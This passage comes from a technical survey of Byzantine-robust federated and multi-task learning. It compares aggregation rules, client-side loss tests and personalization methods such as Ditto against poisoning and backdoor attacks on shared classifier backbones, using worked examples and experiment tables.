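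Apart from logarithmic factors, the algorithm matches the lower bounds if each task has at least about as many examples as the smaller of d and ε²K. With 50 tasks (K = 50), 10% of them malicious (ε = 0.1), ε²K is only 0.5.

#### Results and limits

In a simulation of 40 tasks, eight were malicious. Each task had 50 examples and 50 parameters. The table shows the average error of the honest tasks' models as the differences between tasks grew. In the last column, the distance between a typical task's parameters and the shared ones was nearly the length of the shared parameter vector.

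| Method | Identical tasks | Moderate differences (variance 1.5) | Large differences (variance 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each task alone | 1.87 | 1.90 | 2.04 |
| Plain average | 13.06 | 13.12 | 13.35 |
| Median | 0.41 | 1.44 | 3.21 |
| Krum | 0.99 | 2.17 | 3.99 |
| New algorithm | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.62 |

The median and Krum gave all tasks the same model. When tasks differed greatly, they did far worse than training alone, while the new algorithm still did about 20% better.

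Tian and colleagues also used the phone motion readings from 30 people on which MOCHA and AT2FL were tested. When a quarter of the people's data were corrupted, the new algorithm misclassified 2.3% of the honest people's examples, compared with 5.9% for training alone and 5.0% for the median. Krum misclassified about 30% even without an attack, probably because a model based on one person's update at a time suits the others poorly.

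The attackers in these tests were crude. In the phone data, they flipped the labels and greatly shifted the measurements, without trying to evade the filter. The theory covers attackers that adapt, but it assumes that all tasks have models of the same shape and that the error rises in every direction around the solution. Neither assumption fits a neural network with different heads. The server must also compare matrices with one row and one column for each parameter, so a backbone of a million parameters would require matrices with a trillion entries.

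### Does robustness prevent learning?

*On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (Raynal and Troncoso, 2024) argues that any rule for filtering updates will make mistakes that an attacker can exploit, as long as the participant using it still has something to learn. To accept every useful update and reject every harmful one, the participant would have to know which changes improve the model. It could then search for such changes itself and would not need the others.

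Under a distance-based rule, an attacker can stay within the accepted distance and take many small steps in the same direction. Raynal and Troncoso tested this on handwritten digits with 20 participants, two of whom were malicious and tried to set every parameter of the others' models to zero. In one experiment, each participant shortened any update that was further than a threshold from its own. With a threshold of 0.5, the attackers made slow progress, but honest participants learned nothing in 50 passes over the data even without an attack. With a threshold of 5, honest participants learned quickly, but the attackers had almost complete control after just under 50 passes.

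Another experiment shows how an average score can hide the damage. Ten participants, two of them malicious, trained models to predict diabetes. Under three robust aggregation rules, the models learned to predict "no diabetes" for every patient, yet their error rate settled at 32%, the same as the best result in the study that introduced the system.

A participant that tests updates on its own data faces a similar limit, because it cannot test them on the kinds of data it lacks, which are the kinds it has the most to learn about.

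The argument rules out perfect filtering, but a system can be useful without it. In the numerical example based on the bounds of Tian and colleagues, an ordinary task reduces its error from 0.32 to 0.21 even though a tenth of the tasks are malicious. Raynal and Troncoso's proof also ignores the computation needed to search for good updates. For a large network this would be enormous, so clients might still need each other.

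Small harmful steps do not always add up. In the analysis by Tian and colleagues, the error stays bounded however long the attack lasts, because honest gradients pull the model back. This result assumes that the honest clients' error rises in every direction. A backdoor changes a network in ways that barely raise the error on clean data, so many small steps toward a backdoor can still add up.

### Rules designed for clients that differ

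Two earlier remedies make the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In bucketing, the server puts the clients into small random groups and averages each group. If it pairs up the ten honest clients that sent six values of +1 and four of −1, the median of the pair averages is 0 in 95% of the possible pairings, which is much closer to the true mean of 0.2 than the ordinary median of 1. But one attacker can corrupt a whole pair, so in the worst case a quarter of the clients can corrupt half the pairs.

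Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it, including itself. If the server allows for two attackers among the ten clients, it averages eight updates for each client. The six values of +1 become 0.5, the four values of −1 become 0, and the median is 0.5. Wang and colleagues note that the proof that mixing improves robustness covers only a small share of malicious clients, which by their formula is always below one ninth.

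In tests of both remedies on handwritten digits with 20 clients, bucketing failed with more than four attackers, while the same aggregation rules without it withstood at least six. Mixing worked with as many as nine attackers when clients differed moderately, but failed with six when clients differed strongly.

#### Truncated-quadratic loss

Another approach changes how strongly a distant update can pull on the result. The plain average minimises the sum of squared distances to the updates, so an update's pull grows with its distance. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) uses a loss that is quadratic up to a threshold τ and linear beyond it. A distant update then has a constant pull, however far away it is. In the truncated-quadratic loss of Wang and colleagues, the pull beyond the threshold is zero:

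loss(x) = x²/2 if x ≤ τ, and τ²/2 otherwise

where x is the distance between an update and the result. For the updates 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10, with τ = 0.5, the Huber loss gives 1.125 and the truncated loss gives 1.0. Wang and colleagues prove that the Huber rule's bias grows with the malicious share and with the differences between honest clients.

Their guarantee assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious and that honest gradients stay within a fixed distance of their mean. The squared distance between the result and the honest mean is then at most κ times the honest variance, where

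κ = 4δ / (1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

They prove the same bound for the Huber rule, so the theory does not show that the new rule has a better worst case. The κ in this bound is better than Krum's when 20% of clients are malicious (4 compared with 8), but worse when 45% are malicious (359 compared with 33).

Wang and colleagues call their method order-optimal because, when δ is small, its error depends on δ and G in the same way as the lower bound. But the constants are very different. With 20% malicious clients, the lower bound is 0.05G², while their upper bound approaches 144G² after long training.

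In the experiments, a fraction of the training data was sorted by class before being divided among the clients, so the clients' data differed more when the fraction was higher. The table shows the accuracy on handwritten digits under the worst of six attacks, with six of 20 clients malicious. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Rule | 50% of data sorted | 70% of data sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 86.8% | 9.2% |
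| Trimmed mean | 75.4% | 10.3% |
| Krum | 50.3% | 10.2% |
| Huber loss | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Truncated-quadratic loss | 93.4% | 92.1% |

The truncated loss gains most of its advantage against attacks with large updates. In one such attack, Wang and colleagues made the malicious updates several times as long as the honest average. When attackers stayed close to the honest updates or copied an honest client, the Huber loss did slightly better. With 70% of the data sorted, for example, the Huber loss reached 95.7% against copying attackers, compared with 92.6% for the truncated loss. The truncated loss is therefore good at removing obvious outliers, but these results do not show that it can distinguish an unusual client from a careful attacker.

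An honest minority could also lose all its influence. The server does not know how much the honest clients differ, so it estimates their spread from the median distance to the median update. In the example with six values of +1 and four of −1, the median is 1 and the median distance from it is 0, as if all honest clients agreed. If the rule starts from the median, the threshold is 0 and the four clients have no effect on the result.

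#### Learned weights

Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, let training choose how much each client counts. If fᵢ(θ) is client i's error with the shared model θ, their method looks for the model and the weights that

minimise Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(θ)

The weights must add up to 1, none may exceed a cap, and only a limited number may be above zero. In each round, the server computes a trial model with the old weights, and the clients send back their errors and gradients for it. A client's weight tends to rise if its gradient agrees with the group's weighted gradient and if it reports a low error.

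The guarantee assumes limits on how much honest clients differ in the direction and length of their gradients and in their errors. It also assumes that no malicious update is longer than the longest honest one, which the server can approximate by shortening long updates. If the share of malicious clients is at least a small margin below half, the bias of the combined gradient has an upper limit that grows with the differences between honest clients. As long as this limit is smaller than the length of the true average gradient, the combined gradient points roughly the right way. Parsa and colleagues report that the method consistently did better than existing ones, especially with very different clients and many attackers. In one run on handwritten digits with 40% malicious clients, the malicious clients' weights stayed close to zero while the honest clients' weights settled at higher values.

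Applying the method to different kinds of task would be difficult. Minimising a weighted sum of errors favours clients with low errors, and errors for landmarks and face attributes are on different scales. If B1 in the six-client federation had the highest error only because its task was hard, it could lose its weight. A malicious client could also report an error of zero. The theory allows for such false reports, but its bound weakens as honest clients' errors differ more.

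### Aircraft engines with different faults

The aircraft-engine study by Mitra and colleagues includes both an attack and legitimate differences between clients. Two of its four clients had engines with one type of fault, and the other two had engines with two types.

The table shows the error, in operating cycles, of predicted remaining life when nobody attacked. The test set included both kinds of engine, and the federated figures are averages over five runs.

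| Training method | Error |
|---|---|
| All data in one place | 13.8 |
| Plain average | 16.6 |
| Median or trimmed mean | 16.7 |
| Each client alone | 17.9 |
| Krum | 18.7 |

Krum made the federation less accurate than clients training alone, while the median barely reduced accuracy. With only four clients, the median of each parameter is the average of the two middle values, so it discards less information than Krum.

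Mitra and colleagues say that plain averaging gained almost nothing over training alone, but they base this on a single run with an error of 17.95. In the table's five-run average, plain averaging closes about a third of the gap between training alone and pooling the data.

Private heads reduced the error to 15.0 when each client's model was scored on its own kind of engine. They also seem to have made the backbone updates more alike. When Mitra and colleagues had the server group clients by the similarity of these updates, the server put all four clients in one cluster in each of three runs. This fits the theory of Toso and colleagues, although Mitra and colleagues did not compare the updates with those of a system without private heads.

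Even so, with private heads and plain averaging of the backbones, the backdoor that hid approaching failures worked on 63% of triggered inputs for honest clients and 62% for the attacker. The rate for honest clients ranged from 14% to 100% over five runs. Mitra and colleagues attribute the low rates to runs whose best model came from an early round, before the backdoor had fully developed.

Krum rejected the attacker but could still select an unsuitable update from an honest client. When one client flipped labels or reversed and enlarged its update, four of five runs under Krum ended with an error of about 19 cycles. In the fifth, Krum kept an honest client's update that fitted the others poorly, and the error was about 41 cycles.

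Combining Krum with private heads had cut the backdoor's success rate to 2.8%, but the rate was 14.7% on harder data with six operating conditions. Mitra and colleagues warn that an attacker who adapted to Krum could probably do better.

The combination also raised the prediction error under attack from 15.8 to 17.6 cycles, with each client scored on its own kind of engine. Clients training alone had errors of roughly 15 cycles on engines with one type of fault and 18 on engines with two, an average of about 16.5. The defended federation may therefore have predicted remaining life less accurately than the clients would have alone.

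## Letting each client judge what it receives

A server-side aggregation rule gives every client the same backbone, including clients that would do better without it. Each client can instead decide how much to rely on the others, either by testing the models it receives on its own data or by training a personal model that is only loosely tied to the shared one. Because a client can always fall back on its own model, this approach can work even when most other clients are malicious.

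### Why closeness is a poor test

In systems without a server, clients often learn by diffusion. After every training step, each client takes a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models. When tasks differ, the weights should favour neighbours with related tasks. A common rule makes each model's weight proportional to 1/d², where d is that model's distance from the client's own model before the training step.

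Yu, de Lamare and Yu (2022) show in *Design and Analysis of Robust Resilient Diffusion over Multi-Task Networks Against Byzantine Attacks* that one malicious neighbour can take control of a client under this rule. It sends the client's current model, moved very slightly towards the model the attacker wants. Suppose the client's own training step moved its model by 0.1, an honest neighbour's model is 0.2 away, and the malicious one is 0.01 away. The malicious model gets 98.8% of the weight, so the client's own training has very little effect. If the attacker covers 1% of the remaining distance each round, the client is more than 90% of the way to the attacker's goal after 300 rounds.

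Their remedy scores each model by

(error of the model on the client's data) / d⁴

and drops the one with the highest score. At equal error, the malicious model in the example scores 10,000 times as high as the client's own. The method assumes that each client has at most one malicious neighbour, or a known maximum number, and it drops that many models even when all are honest. In simulations of locating several targets and finding occupied radio frequencies, Yu and colleagues report better results than with existing methods.

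An attacker who knew the rule might still get around it. As written, the formula can also remove the client's own model. If the malicious model were 0.11 away and had about the same error, the client would drop its own model and give the attacker 77% of the weight.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents BALANCE, a method in which each client ignores models that differ too much from its own in direction or length. The client combines the rest without giving closer models extra weight, then mixes the result with its own model in fixed proportions. If its own share is one half, the neighbours together count for at most the other half. The experiments covered nine attacks on five datasets, but all the clients worked on one shared task. With several tasks, a closeness test would reject many honest neighbours and could still accept a harmful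 model that stayed close.

### Weights from the client's own losses

Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Byzantine Resilient Distributed Multi-Task Learning*, replace distance with a more direct measure, which is how well a neighbour's model works on the client's own data. Each round has four steps:

1. The client takes a training step and exchanges models with its neighbours.
2. It computes the loss of every model on its own data and updates a running average for each: φ ← (1 − ν)φ + ν × (latest loss). This is the accumulated loss. In the experiments, ν was 0.05 or 0.1.
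3. It discards every neighbour whose accumulated loss is higher than its own.
4. It averages the remaining models, its own included, with weights proportional to 1/φ.

The weights come from an attempt to bring the combined model as close as possible to θ\*, the best model for the client's task. If aₗ is the weight of model θₗ, this roughly means minimising

Σₗ aₗ² ‖θₗ − θ\*‖²

The client doesn't know θ\*, but if its loss curves upwards at a rate of at least m in every direction, a model's squared distance from θ\* is at most 2/m times the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos replace the squared distance with this bound and treat the lowest possible loss as zero. Each model's optimal weight is then inversely proportional to its loss.

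Suppose client A2 in the six-client federation tests the backbones from A1, A3, B1 and B2 by attaching its own head to each. A1 is malicious, A3 has the same task as A2, and B1 and B2 have a different task.

| Model | Loss on A2's data | Weight without discarding | Weight with discarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2's own | 0.5 | 34% | 44% |
| A3 (related) | 0.4 | 42% | 56% |
| B1 (unrelated) | 1.5 | 11% | 0 |
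| B2 (unrelated) | 2.0 | 8% | 0 |
| A1 (malicious) | 4.0 | 4% | 0 |

A2 drops the models from B1 and A1 because neither helps with A2's task, so it doesn't have to work out whether B1 is honest.

#### What the guarantee covers

When the loss is convex, the loss of an average of models is never higher than the average of their losses. Discarding lowers the weighted average of the losses in the table from 0.85, which is worse than A2's own 0.5, to 0.44. Every loss that remains is at most A2's own, so the combined model can't be worse than the one A2 had just trained, however many neighbours are malicious.

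Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos use this to prove that each honest client's expected excess loss eventually falls to at most

μLσ² / (2m)

where μ is the step size, L limits how fast the gradient changes, and σ² measures the noise in the gradients. The same limit applies to a client training alone. This is the basis for their claim that cooperation is never worse than learning alone. Strictly, the proof compares the models before and after each averaging step, and shows that both ways of training have the same upper limit. It doesn't compare two complete training runs.

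The proof also assumes that the client knows each model's true expected loss, but in practice the client uses the running average, which reacts slowly. Suppose A1 behaves well until its accumulated loss is 0.3, while A2's own is 0.5. If A1 then sends a model with a loss of 4, its accumulated loss rises only to 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.485. This is still below 0.5, so A2 accepts the model and gives it more weight than its own. Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos mention using only the latest batch of data instead, which would remove the delay but make the estimate noisier.

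Neural networks don't have convex losses, so averaging two good networks can produce a bad one, as McMahan and colleagues found for networks with different starting points. A client could guard against this by also testing the combined model and keeping its own model if its own performs better.

This safeguard can also reduce accuracy when every client is honest. Suppose the correct value of a parameter is 0, the client's estimate is −1 and its neighbour's is 1.1. With squared error, the losses are 1 and 1.21, so the client rejects the neighbour's estimate. Averaging the two estimates would have given 0.05, which is very close to the correct value.

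#### The experiments

Li, Abbas and Koutsoukos compared their rule with plain averaging, distance-based weights and training alone in three settings:

- **Locating targets.** Each of 100 clients used noisy sensor readings to locate one of four targets, without knowing which neighbours had the same target.
- **Recognising activities.** Thirty clients, one for each person in the phone dataset also used to test MOCHA, sorted readings into six activities. Ten of them had about a tenth as much data as the others.
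- **Recognising digits.** Five clients had ordinary handwritten digits and five had computer-generated digits on varied backgrounds. Each trained a neural network on 200 to 2,000 images per pass.

Ten of the 30 activity clients and two of the ten digit clients were malicious. In more extreme tests, only one of the 30 activity clients, or one digit client in each group of five, was honest.

The paper plots its results without listing accuracies. The loss-based rule did best in all three settings, with and without attackers. An honest client surrounded by malicious ones did as well as if it had trained alone. Honest clients with little data gained the most, and those that already had good models lost nothing.

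The attacks on the activity and digit clients were easy to detect because the malicious clients sent models whose parameters were all random numbers between 0 and 0.1. Such a model has learned nothing about digits, so any partly trained client has a lower loss than the model it receives and discards it.

In the slightly subtler attack on the locating clients, the malicious clients sent coordinates between 15 and 16, about 7 units from every target. The targets were nearly 10 units or more apart, so a malicious estimate was closer to a client's true target than the estimate of an honest neighbour with a different target. A rule that tried to identify attackers by their errors would have flagged the wrong clients, but the loss-based rule only has to find models that help the client receiving them.

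### Following the shared model at a distance

Ditto, from Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, keeps the server and needs no tests of individual neighbours. The clients train a shared model w in the usual way. Each client k also trains a personal model vₖ, which it never sends to anyone, by minimising

Fₖ(vₖ) + (λ/2) ‖vₖ − w‖²

Fₖ is the error on the client's own data, and the second term pulls the personal model towards the shared one. The client trains alone when λ = 0, and its personal model becomes nearly identical to the shared model when λ is very large.

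Suppose a model has one parameter whose correct value is 0. A client with little data would arrive at 1 on its own. Honest cooperation gives a shared value w of 0, but an attack moves it to 10. If Fₖ is ½(vₖ − 1)², the client's personal value vₖ is (1 + λw) / (1 + λ).

| λ | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 7.00 |
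| Very large | 0 | 10.00 |

As λ falls, both the damage and the help from other clients disappear. At λ = 0.1, the client has lost most of the benefit but still suffers some of the harm.

For a simple estimation problem, Li, Hu and colleagues calculated the best compromise:

λ\* = (σ²/n) · K / (Kτ² + Kₐ(τₐ² − τ²)/(K − 1))

There are K clients with n examples each, σ² is the noise in an example, and τ² is the variance of the correct values across honest clients. Kₐ clients are malicious, and their values have a larger variance, τₐ². With ten clients, and σ²/n and τ² both equal to 1, the best λ is 1 when there are no attackers. If τₐ² is 100, the best λ falls to 0.31 with two attackers and 0.19 with four. This assumes that malicious values scatter around the same centre as honest ones. If the attackers all shifted their values in the same direction, the best λ would probably be smaller.

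#### What Ditto saved

The next table gives honest clients' average accuracy in percent. All clients classified images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or handwritten characters (FEMNIST), so the results come from personalised learning with one kind of task, image classification.

| Data | Attack | One shared model | Each client alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.3 |
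| | Wrong labels, 80% malicious | 75.3 | 87.9 | 90.7 |
| | Enlarged updates, 20% malicious | 55.1 | 87.4 | 90.2 |
| | Enlarged updates, 50% malicious | 27.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
| FEMNIST | None | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| | Wrong labels, 80% malicious | 57.4 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| | Enlarged updates, 10% malicious | 51.7 | 62.2 | 68.5 |
| | Enlarged updates, 20% malicious | 31.4 | 62.0 | 61.3 |

Under attack, Ditto did not collapse as the shared model did, but it lost the gains from cooperation. On FEMNIST, it scored 20.6 points higher than training alone when there was no attack, but 0.7 points lower when 20% of clients sent enlarged updates.

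The clients used their own validation data to choose λ from 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 under strong attacks, and from 0.1, 1 and 2 otherwise. This assumes that a client can tell whether an attack is strong, which may be realistic when enlarged updates wreck the shared model but is less realistic when the attacker is careful.

Ditto also works with a defence on the server. In another FEMNIST test, 20% of clients sent enlarged updates and the server limited the length of updates. The shared model reached an accuracy of only 6.1%, while personal models trained alongside it reached 67.2%. The personal models may have done better partly because they learned from the early rounds, before the shared model was badly corrupted. Li, Hu and colleagues suggest this explanation for their finding that, under this attack, training both models together worked better than fine-tuning a finished shared model.

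#### Why a small λ does not remove a backdoor

Li, Hu and colleagues left backdoor attacks to future work, and Qin and colleagues later found that Ditto gave little or no protection against them. The formula suggests why. In the earlier smile example, the patch weight b is 4 in the shared head, and clean photographs can't correct it. In a client's personal model, only the pull towards the shared value affects b, so b ends up at 4 for any λ above zero.

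A smaller λ only slows b's movement toward the shared value. With a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0.1, b covers 63% of the distance in 1,000 steps. The compromise in the table of errors therefore exists only where the client's own data counteract the attack.

### Matching cooperation to the number of attackers

Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, study how far a client should cooperate when some share of the others is malicious. Each client sends its personal model to all the others, which return gradients for it. The client combines these gradients with a robust rule and moves its model along

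(1 − λ) × (own gradient) + λ × (robust combination)

Here λ runs from 0, for training alone, to 1, for full cooperation.

They first considered clients that each estimate the mean of their own data. For a typical client, the best level in their analysis simplifies to

λ\* = s / ((1 + κ)(s + h))

where s is the error variance of an estimate from the client's own data, and h is the variance of the true means across honest clients. The constant κ measures the weakness of the robust rule, as in the guarantee for Krum, and they set it to f/(n − 2f) for f malicious clients out of n. In their main simulation, s was 11.25, h was 4 and n was 600. The best λ is then 0.74 without attackers, 0.59 with 100 and 0.49 with 150. With 150 attackers, the right level of cooperation halved the error compared with training alone.

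For classifiers with two classes, their approximate answer is

λ\* ≈ (u − Φ) / ((f/n) · G²)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The term u is the uncertainty left by the client's own data, which grows with the complexity of the model and shrinks with the number of examples. Φ measures how much the client's data differ from those of the honest group, and G² how much honest gradients differ.

If Φ is greater than u, the client should train alone even without attackers, because the others' data are too different to help. Otherwise, how much the client should cooperate depends on the share of clients that are malicious. With u = 0.10, Φ = 0.04 and G² = 1, the best λ is 1 when 5% of clients are malicious, 0.6 when 10% are and 0.2 when 30% are.

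The experiments used 20 clients, of which 3, 6 or 9 reversed their updates. Each federation again had one kind of task, either detecting phishing websites or recognising handwritten digits. With nine attackers, full cooperation under a strong robust rule scored below 50%, and clients could do better by training alone. With three or six attackers and little data per client, partial cooperation worked best on the digits.

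A client can't calculate λ\* in practice, because it doesn't know how many others are malicious or how much honest clients differ. It can try several values on validation data, as in Ditto, but clean validation data don't reveal a backdoor. The theory also assumes strongly convex losses and models of the same shape.

The best level may also change during training. *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) describes a method in which each client uses the gradients at each step to choose its collaborators, without fixed groups. The paper lists robustness to adversarial clients as another benefit. But the method relies on noisy estimates of the gradients, and its analysis doesn't cover rounds in which only some clients take part.

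### Where local tests fail

A loss test can help an attacker spread a backdoor, because the better a backdoored model performs the ordinary task, the more weight it receives. In the example with four neighbours, suppose A1 sent a backdoored backbone with a loss of 0.3 on A2's clean photographs. It would pass the test and receive a weight of 43%, compared with 32% for A3 and 26% for A2's own model.

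Reserving a fixed share for the client's own model, as in BALANCE, would dilute the backdoor. A client could also combine tests, as in UBAR, an earlier method described by Fang and colleagues. UBAR first selects the closest neighbours and then excludes those with higher losses. It requires each client to know what share of its neighbours is malicious, and it can't guarantee that every honest client learns an accurate model. Neither test checks for hidden behaviour. PFedBA still succeeded after local training and clean-up, which suggests that clients can't rely on removing a backdoor later.

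Clients with little data can't reliably tell whether a neighbour's model is better than their own. Suppose a client's own model has a true loss of 0.5, a neighbour's has 0.6, and the difference in loss has a standard deviation of 1 across examples. The worse model will look better about a third of the time with 20 test examples, but less than once in a thousand tests with 1,000 examples. Testing on training examples also biases the comparison towards the client's own model, which was fitted to them, so the client may reject a neighbour's model that would do better on new data.

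This is a serious weakness because both formulas for λ\* recommend more cooperation when a client has less data, so the clients that most need help are the least able to choose it safely. Accumulating losses over many rounds reduces the noise if new data keep arriving. For clients with fewer than four validation examples, Li, Hu and colleagues used a fixed λ of 0.1 under strong attacks and 1 otherwise.

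A client can also judge its neighbours by evidence from outside their models. Odeyomi, Olaosebikan and colleagues (2025), in *Online Decentralized Federated Multi-task Learning With Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, assume that physical measurements, such as radio signal strength, give each message a trust value between 0 and 1. The client subtracts 0.5 from each of a neighbour's trust values, adds up the results, and uses the neighbour's model only if the total isn't negative. If an honest neighbour's values average 0.6, the chance of wrongly rejecting it is at most 14% after 100 rounds and 0.005% after 500.

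In simulations with a malicious majority, the method came close to the results without attackers. Odeyomi and colleagues write that no earlier federated learning algorithm could handle such a majority, although the loss-based rule already allowed for one. Their method takes the trust values as given and requires them to be independent from round to round. It might also miss a genuine device with poisoned data, because the device's radio signal could look normal.

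**Testing every neighbour takes a lot of computation.** Six clients that all test each other run 30 tests per round, which is manageable, but 1,000 clients would run 999,000. Le and Moothedath criticise the heavy computation of an earlier scheme in which clients cross-check each other. The method of Allouah and colleagues is even more demanding, because every client in effect runs its own federation, and they acknowledge that it isn't communication-efficient. The loss-based rule takes time proportional to the number of neighbours, so limiting that number helps. Ditto avoids the problem because each client receives only the shared model.

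A committee can also do the testing for everyone. In *C-PFL* (2025), clients share a backbone and keep personal heads, and a committee checks the submitted updates. The committee's membership changes and is drawn from the clients that have contributed the most. The method beat six personalised alternatives by up to 2.89% without attackers and by up to 6.96% when 40% of clients were malicious. With a committee of five, 100 clients would need about 500 tests per round, instead of 9,900 if every client tested every other client's update.

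This saving requires each client to rely on the committee's judgment instead of its own. A malicious client might send good updates until it joins the committee, then approve its accomplices' updates. The experiments covered image and news classification but did not mix different kinds of task. In the six-client federation, a committee made up only of attribute classifiers might reject a useful backbone from a landmark client, so the committee would need members from every task group.

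A neighbour's backbone may not fit the client's head, even if both are good. Suppose A2's backbone puts the smile feature first and the patch feature second, while A3's backbone puts them in the opposite order. A2's head would then treat A3's patch feature as the smile feature, and A2 would discard a useful backbone. If this happened with all its neighbours, A2 would be safe from attack but would learn nothing from the federation. ColNet's clustering by local loss also depends on combining a received backbone with a private head.

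The loss-based experiments avoided this problem because neighbours exchanged complete models for the same kind of task. When tasks have different outputs, a client can't test a neighbour's complete model against its own labels. It could retrain a copy of its own head for a few steps on each neighbour's backbone before measuring the loss. This would be a fairer test of whether the backbone contains useful features, but it would add a short training run for every neighbour. Starting each round from a common backbone would keep the features more closely aligned and reduce the retraining needed.

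Ditto's penalty could apply to the backbone alone, pulling each client's personal backbone towards the shared one but leaving its head free. The clients' outputs would then not need to match. But honest clients with different tasks may pull the shared backbone in opposite directions, so a client with an unusual task might need a small λ even without an attack.
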